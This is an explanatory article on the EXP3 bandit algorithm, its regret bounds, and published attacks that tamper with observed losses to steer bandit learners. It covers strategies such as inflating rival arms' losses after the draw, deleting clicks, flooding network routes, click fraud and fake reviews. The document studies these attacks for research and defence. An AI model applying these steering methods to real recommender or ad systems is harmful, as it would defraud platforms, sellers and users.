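# Hijacking adversarial bandit algorithms such as EXP3 despite worst-case regret guarantees

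## How EXP3 learns and what its regret bound says

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees how well that arm did but not how the others would have done. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", because a gambler facing a row of them must repeatedly choose which one to play. EXP3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", is the classic algorithm for the version of the problem in which an adversary may have chosen the payoffs. *Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995) introduced EXP3 and proved that in the long run it does almost as well as the best single arm. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) showed that, despite this guarantee, an attacker who tampers with the payoffs before they reach the learner can decide which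 arm it ends up choosing.

### The bandit problem, with and without statistics

Suppose an online shop can feature either a kettle or a toaster at the top of its home page. Each visitor is one round. The shop's software shows one of the two products and records whether the visitor clicks, but it can't record whether that visitor would have clicked on the other. Always showing the product with the better record so far may overlook a better one that had a poor start, but showing both equally often means half the visitors see the worse one. Major technology companies use bandit algorithms for choices of this kind, according to Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*, which lists news recommendation, dynamic pricing and ad placement.

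In general, there are K arms and T rounds, and T is called the horizon. In round t, every arm a has a loss ℓₜ(a) from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The learning algorithm, called the learner, picks an arm aₜ and observes only that arm's loss, ℓₜ(aₜ). In the shop, a click is a loss of 0 and no click is a loss of 1. Many papers use rewards instead, and subtracting the reward from 1 gives the loss. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) point out that this conversion doesn't change the problem.

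The older, stochastic version of the problem adds the assumption that each arm has a fixed probability distribution and each round's loss is an independent draw from it. For example, a visitor might have a 6% chance of clicking on the kettle and a 4% chance of clicking on the toaster, both today and in a year's time. The learner can rely on averages because they converge as data accumulates. Algorithms of the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) family compute an average for each arm, add an optimistic margin for uncertainty that shrinks as the arm collects data, and pick the arm that then looks best. Their shortfall against the best arm grows only logarithmically with T.

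Real payoffs often don't follow fixed distributions. Auer and colleagues gave the example of choosing a route for each data packet sent through a network, where a route's performance is unlikely to follow any stationary distribution. When the assumption of fixed distributions fails, UCB's guarantee can fail badly. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) note in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that UCB's shortfall grows in proportion to T on certain fixed sequences of payoffs.

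The adversarial version drops the assumption and requires only that losses lie between 0 and 1. The losses may follow any sequence within those limits, including one designed by an opponent with full knowledge of the learner's algorithm to make it do badly. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi picture a casino whose owner sets the payout of every machine in every round. Ma and Zhou call this opponent the environmental adversary. The opponent is mainly a proof device, because a guarantee that holds for the worst sequence also holds for every other sequence, whether it results from fashion, the weather or malice.

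### Regret

No learner can promise a small total loss against such an opponent, who could simply give every arm loss 1 in every round. A learner can promise to do nearly as well as the best single arm. The regret over T rounds is

R_T = E[ Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) ] − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a),

where the expectation E averages over the learner's own random choices. Suppose that over a million visits the kettle would have collected a total loss of 940,000 and the toaster 960,000, and that the learner collects 941,500 on average. Its regret is 1,500, or 0.0015 per visitor. If nobody ever clicks on anything, the regret is zero, however bad the business.

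An algorithm is "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average regret per round goes to zero. If its regret bound is of order T^α, the exponent α is its regret rate.

The benchmark is modest because it is only the best single arm. If the kettle sells in winter and the toaster in summer, a shop that switched with the seasons would beat both arms, but regret doesn't account for that. Auer and his co-authors later called the comparison with a single arm "weak regret" to distinguish it from comparisons with sequences that switch arms. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi add that the comparison can become vacuous when conditions change so much that every arm does poorly over the whole run.

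### The algorithm line by line

EXP3 has one parameter, a positive number η called the learning rate. In the loss version each round runs as follows.

1. EXP3 holds a positive weight wₜ(a) for every arm. All weights start at 1.
2. It divides each weight by the sum of all of them, which gives the selection probabilities πₜ(a).
3. It draws an arm aₜ at random according to these probabilities and observes the loss ℓₜ(aₜ).
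4. It forms an estimated loss ℓ̂ₜ(a) for every arm. For the arm it drew, the estimate is the observed loss divided by the selection probability, ℓₜ(aₜ)/πₜ(aₜ). For every other arm the estimate is 0.
5. It multiplies each weight by exp(−η ℓ̂ₜ(a)) and goes on to the next round.

The estimate looks odd at first sight. An arm that the learner did not try gets 0, the best possible loss, while the arm it did try can get a number far above 1. On average the two errors cancel. With probability πₜ(a) the draw picks arm a and the estimate is ℓₜ(a)/πₜ(a); with probability 1 − πₜ(a) the draw picks another arm and the estimate is 0. The expected value is therefore

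πₜ(a) · ℓₜ(a)/πₜ(a) + (1 − πₜ(a)) · 0 = ℓₜ(a).

Such an estimate is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals each arm's true loss, even though the learner observes only one arm per round. This holds however the losses arise, provided that ℓₜ(a) does not depend on which arm is drawn in round t and that every arm has a positive selection probability, which exponential weights ensure.

For the same loss, EXP3 changes an arm's weight more when the arm had a lower probability of being picked. For K = 2 and T = 1,000,000, the learning rate that minimises the regret bound is about 0.00083. Suppose the toaster's selection probability has fallen to 0.01, EXP3 picks it anyway, and the visitor does not click. The loss is 1, and the estimated loss is 1/0.01 = 100. EXP3 multiplies the toaster's weight by exp(−0.083), or about 0.92, which lowers its selection probability from 1% to roughly 0.92%. If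 EXP3 had picked the kettle instead, at probability 0.99, and the visitor had not clicked, the estimated loss would have been about 1.01 and the kettle's weight would have fallen by less than 0.1%. The change in the toaster's weight is about a hundred times as large because EXP3 picks the toaster only about once in a hundred rounds.

A click counts as a loss of 0, so the estimated loss is also 0 and no weight changes. Weights in this version of EXP3 never increase, so an arm's selection probability rises only when other arms lose weight.

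Auer and colleagues originally stated EXP3 in terms of rewards, in 1995. They built it around an older algorithm, Hedge, which requires the payoffs of all arms, so EXP3 estimated the missing ones. It also chose an arm uniformly at random with a small probability γ. This kept every arm's selection probability at or above γ/K, so that a good arm with a bad start would still get further trials. The regret bound in that first paper was of order T^(2/3), which *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) improved to order √T. The uniform mixing later turned out to be unnecessary for this bound, an observation that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi credit to Stoltz in 2005.

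### The regret bound

With a constant learning rate, the loss version of EXP3 satisfies

R_T ≤ (log K)/η + ηTK/2

for every sequence of losses, where log is the natural logarithm. The proof follows the sum of all weights, Wₜ. This sum starts at K, and after T rounds it cannot be smaller than the weight of any one arm a, which by then is exp(−η Σₜ ℓ̂ₜ(a)). If some arm has a low estimated total loss, the sum must therefore stay fairly large. The learner's own losses push it the other way. The inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2, valid for x ≥ 0, yields

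log(Wₜ₊₁/Wₜ) ≤ −η Σₐ πₜ(a) ℓ̂ₜ(a) + (η²/2) Σₐ πₜ(a) ℓ̂ₜ(a)².

The first sum on the right equals the learner's loss, ℓₜ(aₜ), because multiplying by the selection probability cancels the division by it in the estimate. The second sum is at most 1/πₜ(aₜ), whose average over the random draw is K. Summing over the rounds, combining the upper and lower limits on the final sum, dividing by η and taking the average gives the bound for any arm a, including the best one.

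The two terms pull in opposite directions. With a small η the weights move slowly and the learner spends many rounds on bad arms before it has shifted away from them; (log K)/η is the price of that. With a large η a few unlucky draws can throw the weights about, and ηTK/2 is the price of the noise. The sum of the two is smallest where they are equal, at

η = √(2 log K / (TK)), which gives R_T ≤ √(2TK log K).

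The regret is thus of order √(TK log K), and EXP3's regret rate α is 1/2. For two arms and a million rounds, each term is about 833 and the bound is about 1,665, or 0.0017 per round. A learning rate ten times too large or too small would raise the bound to about 8,400. Over 10,000 rounds the bound is about 167, or 0.017 per round, so running a hundred times as many rounds cuts the bound on average regret to a tenth. A learner that does not know T in advance can use a decreasing learning rate of √(log K/(tK)) in round t, for which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a bound of 2√(TK log K).

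No algorithm can guarantee much lower regret than EXP3. Auer and colleagues proved that for every learner and every horizon T of at least K rounds, there are losses on which the expected regret is at least √(KT)/20. The idea is that some arm must be tried at most T/K times, which is too few to tell whether it is better than the rest by a margin of about √(K/T). A learner that misses a margin of that size in most of the T rounds has regret of about √(KT). EXP3's regret bound is larger than this lower bound by a constant times √(log K), and Audibert and Bubeck removed the logarithmic factor in 2009 with a different way of turning estimated losses into probabilities.

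### Why the learner must choose at random

A deterministic learner cannot have such a bound. An opponent who knows its rule can simulate it before the game and write down a full sequence of losses that, in every round, gives loss 1 to the arm the learner will pick and loss 0 to another. With two arms, the learner's total loss is then T. The two arms' totals also add up to T, so the better arm has a total of at most T/2, and the regret is at least T/2. Over a million rounds, that is at least 500,000, compared with EXP3's bound of 1,665.

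Random choice removes the information the opponent needs for this trick. The opponent may know the algorithm and may even compute the selection probabilities, but it must fix the losses before the draw, so it cannot target the arm that will be drawn. The learner's expected loss in that round is the probability-weighted average of the arms' losses. With two equally likely arms, a loss of 1 on one and 0 on the other gives the learner an expected loss of 1/2, whichever arm the opponent punishes. To build up regret, the opponent has to keep one arm better than the weighted average for many rounds. The loss estimates then reflect the difference, the probability moves to the better arm, and the gap between the learner's expected loss and that arm's loss closes. If the opponent instead keeps changing which arm is good, no single arm does well over the whole run, so the benchmark gets worse too.

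EXP3's regret bound requires the adversary to set the losses before the learner draws an arm. An opponent who saw the draw first could give the drawn arm loss 1 every round, and regret would again be T/2. In the standard protocol, nobody moves after the draw. A party who changes the observed loss after the draw and before it reaches the learner is an attacker, not the environmental adversary.

### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

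Adversaries that cannot see the learner's current draw can differ in whether they respond to earlier ones. An oblivious adversary ignores the learner's choices, so we can treat the whole table of losses, T rows by K columns, as fixed before the first round. An adaptive, or non-oblivious, adversary may fill in each row after seeing which arms the learner picked in earlier rounds. In the shop example, the change of seasons is oblivious, while a rival that cuts its own kettle price whenever the kettle appears on the shop's home page is adaptive.

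Regret has its plain meaning only when losses are oblivious. The sum of the kettle's column is then exactly what the shop would have lost by showing the kettle to everyone. Against the adaptive rival, showing the kettle to everyone would have provoked more price cuts, and so different losses from those in the formula. Auer and colleagues conceded in 1995 that the definition is "a bit strange" for such opponents. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) proposed policy regret, which compares the learner's losses with those that a different sequence of choices would have produced. Ma and Zhou assume that the environment's losses are oblivious, so this ambiguity does not affect their results on hijacking.

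Whether the adversary is oblivious or adaptive also affects what EXP3's bound covers. The proof compares the learner with each arm separately and averages over the random draws, so it bounds the regret against the arm that is best on average. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this the pseudo-regret. With oblivious losses, the best arm is the same whatever the learner draws, so the pseudo-regret equals the expected regret. An adaptive adversary can make different arms best in different runs, and the expected regret can then exceed the pseudo-regret that the bound limits.

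### Averages and single runs

Even with oblivious losses, the bound applies to the average regret over many runs of the algorithm, and a single run can go much worse. This is because EXP3 divides each observed loss by the probability of selecting that arm, which can be very small. At a selection probability of 0.0001, a loss of 1 gives an estimate of 10,000. With the learning rate of 0.00083, this one observation removes more than 99.9% of the arm's weight. If the arm later becomes the best one, the learner may take a very long time to return to it. Auer and colleagues calculated that for their version of EXP3 the variance of the total return is about T^(3/2), so the regret in an actual run might reach the order of T^(3/4), which is about 31,600 for a million rounds.

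EXP3.P is a variant of EXP3 whose regret bound holds with high probability, meaning in all but a small fraction δ of runs. It works with rewards and keeps the uniform mixing, but adds a bonus to each arm's estimate. The bonus is inversely proportional to the arm's selection probability, so it favours arms that the learner has rarely tried. In the version that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyse, the regret stays below 5.15√(TK log(K/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

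The mixing has a drawback, which is that the learner keeps trying bad arms at a steady rate long after it has identified them. Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, showed that high-probability bounds do not require mixing, contrary to what many researchers had believed. His variant, Exp3-IX, changes only the loss estimate, which becomes ℓₜ(aₜ)/(πₜ(aₜ) + γ) for the drawn arm, with a small constant γ. The estimate is now slightly too low on average, but it can never exceed 1/γ. In the same example with two arms and a million rounds, Neu's setting γ = η/2 reduces the estimate of 10,000 to about 1,940. The arm loses about 80% of its weight and keeps a realistic chance of another trial. When the learner tunes its parameters to a chosen δ, the bound is about 2√(2TK log(K/δ)). For δ = 0.01, this is roughly 9,200, compared with 16,800 for EXP3.P.

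## The attacker who alters the losses

The bounds in the previous section assume that the learner sees the losses its environment produced. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) dropped this assumption in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*. They showed that an attacker who can change each payoff before the learner sees it can steer UCB's choices. Ma and Zhou then considered the same kind of attacker against EXP3 and other adversarial bandit algorithms.

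### One round under attack

In Ma and Zhou's model, the environment fixes every arm's loss in every round before the first round. Each round t then runs as follows.

1. The learner draws an arm aₜ from its current selection probabilities.
2. The environment produces that arm's loss, ℓₜ(aₜ).
3. The attacker sees the arm and the loss.
4. The attacker replaces the loss with a number ℓ̃ₜ from 0 to 1, or leaves it unchanged.
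5. The learner sees only ℓ̃ₜ and updates its weights as if the environment had produced it.

Suppose the attacker wants the online shop to feature the toaster. The software shows the kettle, the visitor clicks, and the true loss is 0. The attacker deletes the click from the record. The learner then receives a loss of 1, just as it would if the visitor had ignored the kettle.

Jun and colleagues let their attacker make changes of any size, so a single extreme value could badly distort an arm's average. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* that a system that collects clicks or star ratings would probably filter out or flag such a value. Ma and Zhou's limit of 0 to 1 rules out such values.

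Their attacker knows the learner's regret rate α, or at least an upper bound on it, but doesn't know future losses or which algorithm the learner runs. An attack that needs no more than this is victim-agnostic. Jun and colleagues, by contrast, wrote one attack for UCB and another for ε-greedy, an algorithm that usually picks the arm with the best average so far but occasionally picks one at random.

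The attacker has a target arm and two aims. The learner should choose the target arm in T − o(T) rounds on average, and the average attack cost should be o(T). Here o(T) stands for any quantity that grows more slowly than T, so that its share of T shrinks to zero. For example, 10√T is 10% of 10,000 rounds but only 1% of a million. The attack cost is the sum of all the changes, regardless of their direction:

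C = Σₜ |ℓ̃ₜ − ℓₜ(aₜ)|.

An attacker who achieves both aims has hijacked the learner. The difficulty is in achieving them together, because an attacker who didn't care how much they altered the losses could report a loss of 0 for the target arm and 1 for every other arm in all T rounds.

Under this definition, making the other arms look worse has a much lower cost than making the target arm look better. Jun and colleagues note that an attacker who makes the target look better by a fixed amount must make that change in nearly every round, since a successful attack means that the learner nearly always chooses the target. The total cost is then of order T. If the attacker makes the other arms look worse instead, the learner soon stops choosing them and the attacker no longer has to change the losses.

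### Before or after the draw

The attacker needs to alter the losses so little because it moves after the learner has drawn an arm. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) studied an adversary that must make its changes before the draw, without knowing which arm the learner will pick. This adversary knows the learner's selection probabilities and past choices. It also sees the current losses of all arms, which Ma and Zhou's attacker does not.

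Researchers usually call a change before the draw "corruption" and a change after it an "attack". Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, use the terms "medium adversary" and "strong adversary" for the parties who make them. They also point out that the two lines of research measure cost differently. Attack cost is the sum C above. The cost of corruption is

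C′ = Σₜ maxₐ |ℓ̃ₜ(a) − ℓₜ(a)|,

where ℓ̃ₜ(a) is the altered loss of arm a. This sum counts the largest change to any arm in each round, whether or not the learner draws that arm. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) use the same measure in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*.

In one of Ma and Zhou's simulations, two arms had constant losses, 0.5 for the target arm and 0 for the other. The attacker reported a loss of 1 whenever EXP3 drew the other arm and left the target's loss unchanged. Over a million rounds, EXP3 drew the other arm only about 14,500 times, each of which added 1 to C.

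An adversary who moves before the draw would have to raise the other arm's loss to 1 in all million rounds, because EXP3 might draw that arm in any of them. C′ would be 1,000,000, about 70 times as large. EXP3 would behave the same way in both cases, since it receives only the loss of the arm it draws.

An adversary could make smaller changes by lowering the target's loss to 0.25 and raising the other arm's to 0.25 in every round. C′ counts only the larger of the two changes, so it would total 250,000. If C′ were much smaller, the other arm would have the lower total loss, and EXP3 could not choose the target in nearly every round without violating its regret bound. Over 1,000 rounds, the attack cost and C′ are still close, at 185 and 250. As T grows, the attack cost per round falls towards zero, while C′ per round stays at 0.25.

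Moving after the draw also lets the attacker react to what the learner has just done. Wang and colleagues observe that EXP3's random choice does not protect it from an attacker who sees the chosen arm before acting. In *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions*, however, Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2020) remark that the standard adversarial problem already includes corruption. EXP3's regret bound therefore covers the altered losses too.

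### An attack that never looks

The order of moves matters less for a deterministic algorithm such as UCB, because an opponent can predict its next choice. *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Kumar and Abernethy, 2021) presents an attack that follows a fixed schedule, ignores the learner's choices, and still changes the losses very little in total. The attacker sets every arm's loss to 1 in the first phase, sets the target arm's loss to 0 and all others to 1 in the second, and then leaves the losses unaltered.

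In the simulation, two arms had average losses of 0.1 and 0.2, and the attacker's target was the worse arm. Out of 50,000 rounds, the attacker altered the losses in 34 during the first phase and 66 during the second. UCB then almost never chose the better arm again.

During the first phase, UCB tries each arm about 17 times and records a loss of 1 every time. UCB picks the arm with the lowest average loss after subtracting a margin for uncertainty, which in this version is √(log T/n) after n observations. For the better arm the margin is about 0.80, so its adjusted loss is about 0.20. The target ends the second phase with an average loss of about 0.20 before its own margin is subtracted, so its adjusted loss is lower. UCB therefore keeps choosing the target and collects no new data that could correct the better arm's record.

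Xu and colleagues proved that the same timetable works against ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best given the data. All three algorithms rely on each arm's average reward and number of observations. The attack requires that the target arm's average reward not be too close to zero.

EXP3 doesn't use averages, and Xu and colleagues note that it is robust to this kind of corruption. Its regret bound gives an idea of how robust. For two arms and 50,000 rounds, the observed regret, computed from the altered losses, is at most about 372. An attacker who changes 100 rounds can shift the learner's total loss and the better arm's total loss by at most 100 each, so the true regret, computed from the original losses, is at most about 572. The target's loss is 0.1 higher on average than the better arm's, so EXP3 chooses the target in at most about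 5,720 rounds on average, or 11%. This calculation requires the target to be clearly worse than the better arm.

### Which real cases fit the model

Ma and Zhou's attacker sees every choice and can rewrite any loss. Someone with access to the learner's own data would have this power. Jun and colleagues explain that large systems choose arms, collect payoffs and update the algorithm in separate places, so the system has to match each payoff to the choice that produced it and send the pair to the learning software. An intruder at either step would see both and could change the payoff. This would alter only the record of the visitor's click on the kettle, not the click itself. Jun and colleagues give two examples of possible damage: showing selected news articles to readers of one political camp, and steering most patients in a clinical trial towards one treatment.

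**Network flooding** also comes close to the model. Yang and colleagues describe a learner that chooses routes through a network, with the delay as its loss. An attacker who detects the learner's packets on a route can flood it with dummy packets and slow it down. The flooding happens after the learner's choice, as the model requires, but the attacker would have to monitor every route to see every choice. The attacker can also only add delay, but that is enough for the simpler of Ma and Zhou's two attacks, which only raises losses.

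Unlike the intruder in the data system, this attacker changes the real outcome, because the packets do arrive late. Yang and colleagues therefore count the altered payoff as what the learner actually receives. They add that counting the original payoff instead changes the regret by at most the attack budget, the upper limit on the attack cost. If the budget is o(T), the difference per round shrinks to zero as T grows.

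In **click fraud**, the attacker controls only some of the rounds. Lykouris and colleagues describe a bot that repeatedly makes searches that bring up a certain ad but never clicks on it, which makes the ad seem unpopular and benefits its competitor. The bot sees the ad before deciding whether to click, so in its own rounds it acts after the algorithm's random draw, although Lykouris and colleagues model it as an adversary who acts before the draw. The bot changes only the feedback the algorithm receives, not what genuine users do or how interested they are in the ad.

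Advertising platforms also try to remove such traffic. According to *Invalid clicks*, Google removes clicks it judges invalid from campaign metrics and bills. This protects a bandit algorithm only if the algorithm learns from the filtered data. Google also says it may need several weeks to recognise a suspicious pattern, and the algorithm could learn from the false data in the meantime.

Ma and Zhou give coupons as an example of how a seller might alter losses, but coupons fit the attack poorly. A coupon lowers the target arm's loss by making the seller's product more attractive. An attacker can save money by raising the losses of rival products, which a coupon cannot do. A seller who has to discount every sale by a fixed amount pays a total of order T.

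Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019) analysed this situation in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*. Each seller in their model can change only its own payoff, only when the platform chooses its product, and only within a budget. It doesn't see how often the platform chooses its rivals. If a seller's product is worse than the best one by Δ per round, UCB chooses it at most 3/Δ times per unit of budget, plus a number of times that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. If Δ is 0.1, a budget of 1,000 adds at most 30,000 choices, or 3% of a million rounds.

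Feng and colleagues proved similar limits for ε-greedy and Thompson sampling. If the sellers' combined budget is o(T), all three algorithms still choose the best product in all but o(T) rounds. But all three can fail against an attacker who can make the best product look worse. A coupon also changes the real outcome, because the customer gets a better deal and the seller pays for it.

**Fake reviews** fit the standard model least well, although papers on these attacks often cite them as motivation. Zeng and colleagues argue that nobody can keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of genuine customers, but that an attacker can register fake accounts. A fake reviewer can rate any product at any time without seeing what the platform recommends. The standard model therefore gives a fake reviewer too much control over genuine feedback and too little freedom to add false feedback. It also measures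 the attacker's effort by the size of each change, when that effort depends on the number of fake reviews.

Even with these restrictions, Zeng and colleagues proved that o(T) fake records, all within the valid range, can make UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling choose the target in nearly all rounds. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) restricts the attacker further, allowing fake records to be added only before the platform starts operating. The hardest target for such an attacker is an arm whose average reward is close to the lowest possible value. For two arms and a million rounds, the paper's formula for the fewest fake records needed to attack UCB successfully gives roughly 59,000.

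About two thirds of these records are favorable to the target, and the rest are unfavorable to its rival. Favorable records are worthwhile here because the attacker has to add each one only once, and it stays in the target's average. The result also matches real sellers' behavior. The paper cites research on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in exchange for five-star reviews.

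These results do not apply directly to EXP3. Anyone who can post a review can shift an average, but EXP3 divides each loss by the probability of drawing that arm. A review of a product that the platform did not show to the reviewer has no such probability, so EXP3's update rule cannot use it.

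## Why a regret bound does not prevent steering

EXP3's regret bound holds for every table of losses between 0 and 1, including one chosen by an attacker. Ma and Zhou's attack relies on this. A learner that sees only altered losses behaves exactly as it would if they were genuine, so its regret bound applies to the altered losses. If the target arm is clearly the best under those losses, the bound implies that the learner chooses it in nearly every round.

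### Altered losses look like genuine ones

Suppose two shops run identical copies of EXP3 with the same random numbers. In the first shop, some visitors click on the kettle, but an attacker deletes all of those clicks. In the second, there is no attacker, and no visitor ever clicks on the kettle. Visitors respond to the toaster the same way in both shops.

Both copies start with equal weights, so they draw the same product for the first visitor. Both record the same loss if it is the toaster, and a loss of 1 if it is the kettle. Their weights therefore stay identical, and they keep drawing the same products for all million visitors. The second shop faces an ordinary adversarial bandit problem, so the regret bound holds there. The first shop makes the same choices and records the same losses, so its regret obeys the same bound when we calculate it from the altered losses.

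Ma and Zhou call this the equivalence of attack. It applies to every bandit algorithm because such an algorithm observes only the loss of the arm it draws in each round, so a cleverer update rule can't simply remove the problem. In the second shop, EXP3 is right to drop the kettle. An algorithm that kept showing the kettle in the first shop would also keep showing it in the second, and would lose potential toaster clicks there for no benefit. An algorithm can guard against false losses only by accepting a weaker guarantee when the losses are genuine. ExpRb, which Yang and colleagues designed for a known attack budget, does this.

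EXP3's bound requires an opponent to set the losses before the draw. The attacker acts after the draw but still meets this requirement, because its rule already determines what it would report for each arm: the true loss for the toaster and 1 for the kettle. These two values form a complete row of losses that doesn't depend on which arm the learner draws. Ma and Zhou call the full table of such rows a template. The attacker can follow the template without knowing the toaster's future losses, since it passes them on unchanged.

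The regret bound applies to the template, which lists the loss the attacker would report for each arm if it were drawn. It would not apply to a table that held the altered loss for the drawn arm and the true losses for the others, because each row would then depend on the draw. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, cautions that the usual formula for expected regret can fail when the altered losses and the drawn arm depend on each other. Suppose an attacker reports a loss of 1 for whichever of two arms the learner draws. In the template, both arms have loss 1 in every round, so the regret is zero. If the undrawn arm is given a loss of 0 in each round instead, the same run has a regret of at least T/2.

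### How the bound moves the learner to the target

Suppose the toaster's loss is 0.5 in every round and the attacker reports 1 for the kettle. Each time the learner draws the kettle, it adds 0.5 to its regret on the altered losses. With the best learning rate, EXP3 keeps this regret below about 1,665 over a million rounds, so it can draw the kettle at most about 3,330 times on average, or in 0.3% of rounds.

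If the target beats every other arm by at least ρ in the template, and the learner's regret on the template is at most R, then the learner chooses other arms at most R/ρ times. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use the same arithmetic for stochastic bandits without an attacker. They write the regret as a sum over arms of each arm's gap to the best arm multiplied by the expected number of times the learner chooses it. In their setting, low regret shows that the learner rarely picks arms that really are worse. The same arithmetic holds under attack, but the attacker changes which arms appear to be worse.

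A better regret bound therefore makes the learner easier to steer. Halving R halves the number of rounds in which the learner can choose anything but the target. Software that picks a product by tossing a coin is impossible to steer, because it shows the toaster to half the visitors whatever losses it receives, but its regret grows by half the gap in every round. A no-regret learner avoids this constant regret per round by responding to its losses, which lets an attacker steer it.

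The attacker needs a margin ρ large enough that always choosing another arm would exceed EXP3's regret bound. If the toaster looked better by only 0.001 per round, the margin would be too small, because choosing the kettle in all million rounds would produce a regret of 1,000, which the bound permits. Zeng and colleagues observe that existing attacks typically create the margin by making the other arms look worse, which is easy as long as the target's own loss stays well below 1.

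### Observed, true and mixed regret

Under attack, the word "regret" can refer to three different quantities. Observed regret uses the altered losses throughout:

E[ Σₜ ℓ̃ₜ(aₜ) ] − minₐ Σₜ ℓ̃ₜ(a).

True regret uses the losses that the environment produced:

E[ Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) ] − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a).

Yang and colleagues use a mixture, which charges the learner for the altered losses but compares it with the best arm on the original ones:

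E[ Σₜ ℓ̃ₜ(aₜ) ] − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a).

True and mixed regret have the same comparison term, so they differ by no more than the attack budget. This bound does not extend to observed regret, because the attack also changes the arm that serves as the benchmark.

In Ma and Zhou's simulation, the attacker raised the other arm's loss from 0 to 1 and left the target arm's loss at 0.5. The results show how much the two kinds of regret can differ. Both can be calculated from the number of times EXP3 drew each arm.

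| Rounds | Observed regret | Per round | True regret | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93 | 0.093 | 408 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 436 | 0.044 | 4,564 | 0.46 |
| 100,000 | 1,835 | 0.018 | 48,165 | 0.48 |
| 1,000,000 | 7,250 | 0.007 | 492,750 | 0.49 |

Observed regret per round falls towards zero, as it should for a no-regret algorithm. True regret per round rises towards 0.5, the worst value possible in this problem. Over a million rounds, the mixed regret is 507,250, which is the true regret plus the attack cost of 14,500. The observed regret of 7,250 is higher than 1,665 because the lower figure was calculated for the best learning rate, and the simulation evidently used another.

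Changes totalling 14,500 thus opened a gap of 485,500 between observed and true regret. Ito notes that the two can differ by at most twice the corruption, but his measure of corruption, C′, also counts changes to arms that the learner doesn't draw. C′ is 1,000,000 here because the other arm's total loss rises by that much in the benchmark, even though the attacker makes only the 14,500 changes that the learner sees. Observed regret is low in this case because the alternative looks bad. Arora and colleagues describe a similar weakness without an attacker, in an algorithm whose regret stays low because it provokes high losses on every arm.

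The appropriate definition of regret depends on what the attacker changes. Ito recommends using the original losses if only the learner's observations are corrupted, and the altered losses if the corruption affects the outcomes themselves. True regret therefore suits an attack in which an intruder deletes clicks from a database. The mixed definition suits network flooding best, because the flood delays the learner's packets but does not slow the other routes.

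Yang and colleagues also proved that the damage in the simulation is typical of algorithms that do not account for attacks. Their theorem covers every algorithm, including EXP3, whose regret is of order √T on all two-armed problems. In their construction, one arm is better than the other by Δ on average. Whenever the learner draws the better arm, the attacker reduces the payoff by 2Δ on average, so that arm appears worse by Δ.

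For example, suppose 60% of visitors click on the kettle and 50% on the toaster. The attacker deletes a third of the kettle's clicks, lowering its apparent click rate to 40%. With a regret bound of 1,665, EXP3 shows the kettle to at most 16,650 of a million visitors on average. The attacker therefore deletes at most about 3,330 clicks, and the shop gets at least 98,000 fewer clicks than if it had always shown the kettle.

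To get the general result, Yang and colleagues let the gap Δ shrink slowly as T grows. For any ε between 0 and 1/8, a budget of order T^(1/2+2ε) is enough to cause regret of order T^(1−ε), with probability approaching 1. If ε is 0.1, the budget is of order T^0.7 and the regret is of order T^0.9.

### Low true regret can still mean capture

An algorithm whose true regret stays low under attack would prevent the losses in the table, but it would not always prevent hijacking. True regret measures what the learner loses, and the attacker may want something that causes the learner little loss.

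If a learner chooses the target arm in every round, its true regret is the target's total loss minus the best arm's total loss. A bound on true regret rules out this complete capture only if that difference is larger than the bound. Ma and Zhou give an example in which it isn't. One arm has a loss of 1 − 1/√T in every round and the other has a loss of 1, so for T = 10,000 the losses are 0.99 and 1. A learner that always chooses the worse arm then has a true regret of 100. EXP3's bound for two arms and 10,000 rounds is about 167, so EXP3 could choose the worse arm in every round without violating its guarantee.

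The same holds for any other horizon T if the gap between the two arms' losses is 1/√T, since always choosing the worse arm then gives a regret of √T and EXP3's bound is about 1.67√T. The gap therefore has to shrink as the horizon grows. If the losses stayed at 0.99 and 1 for a million rounds, always choosing the worse arm would give a regret of 10,000, far more than the bound of 1,665.

Even a regret of only 100 in 10,000 rounds may be everything the learner had to gain. In the shop, a product that one visitor in a hundred clicks on has an average loss of 0.99, and a product that nobody clicks on has a loss of 1. A shop steered to the second product would miss about 100 clicks over 10,000 rounds, which is all the clicks it could have had.

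In Ma and Zhou's other case, the learner loses nothing. Two products tie for the highest click-through rate, and a fair recommender would show each half the time. The seller of one product wants it shown every time. If the attack succeeds, the recommender gets as many clicks as before and its true regret is zero. Suppose both products have a click rate of 5% and a million visitors come. The favoured seller gets about 50,000 clicks instead of 25,000, and the other seller gets none, a loss that the regret formula doesn't count.

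A regret bound can permit steering even when two products aren't equally good in every round. Suppose a kettle sells better in winter and a toaster sells better in summer, but their totals for the year are equal. A shop that shows the toaster all year has zero regret against the best single arm. An attacker could therefore make the shop do this without violating the bound, even though the toaster is the worse choice for half the year.

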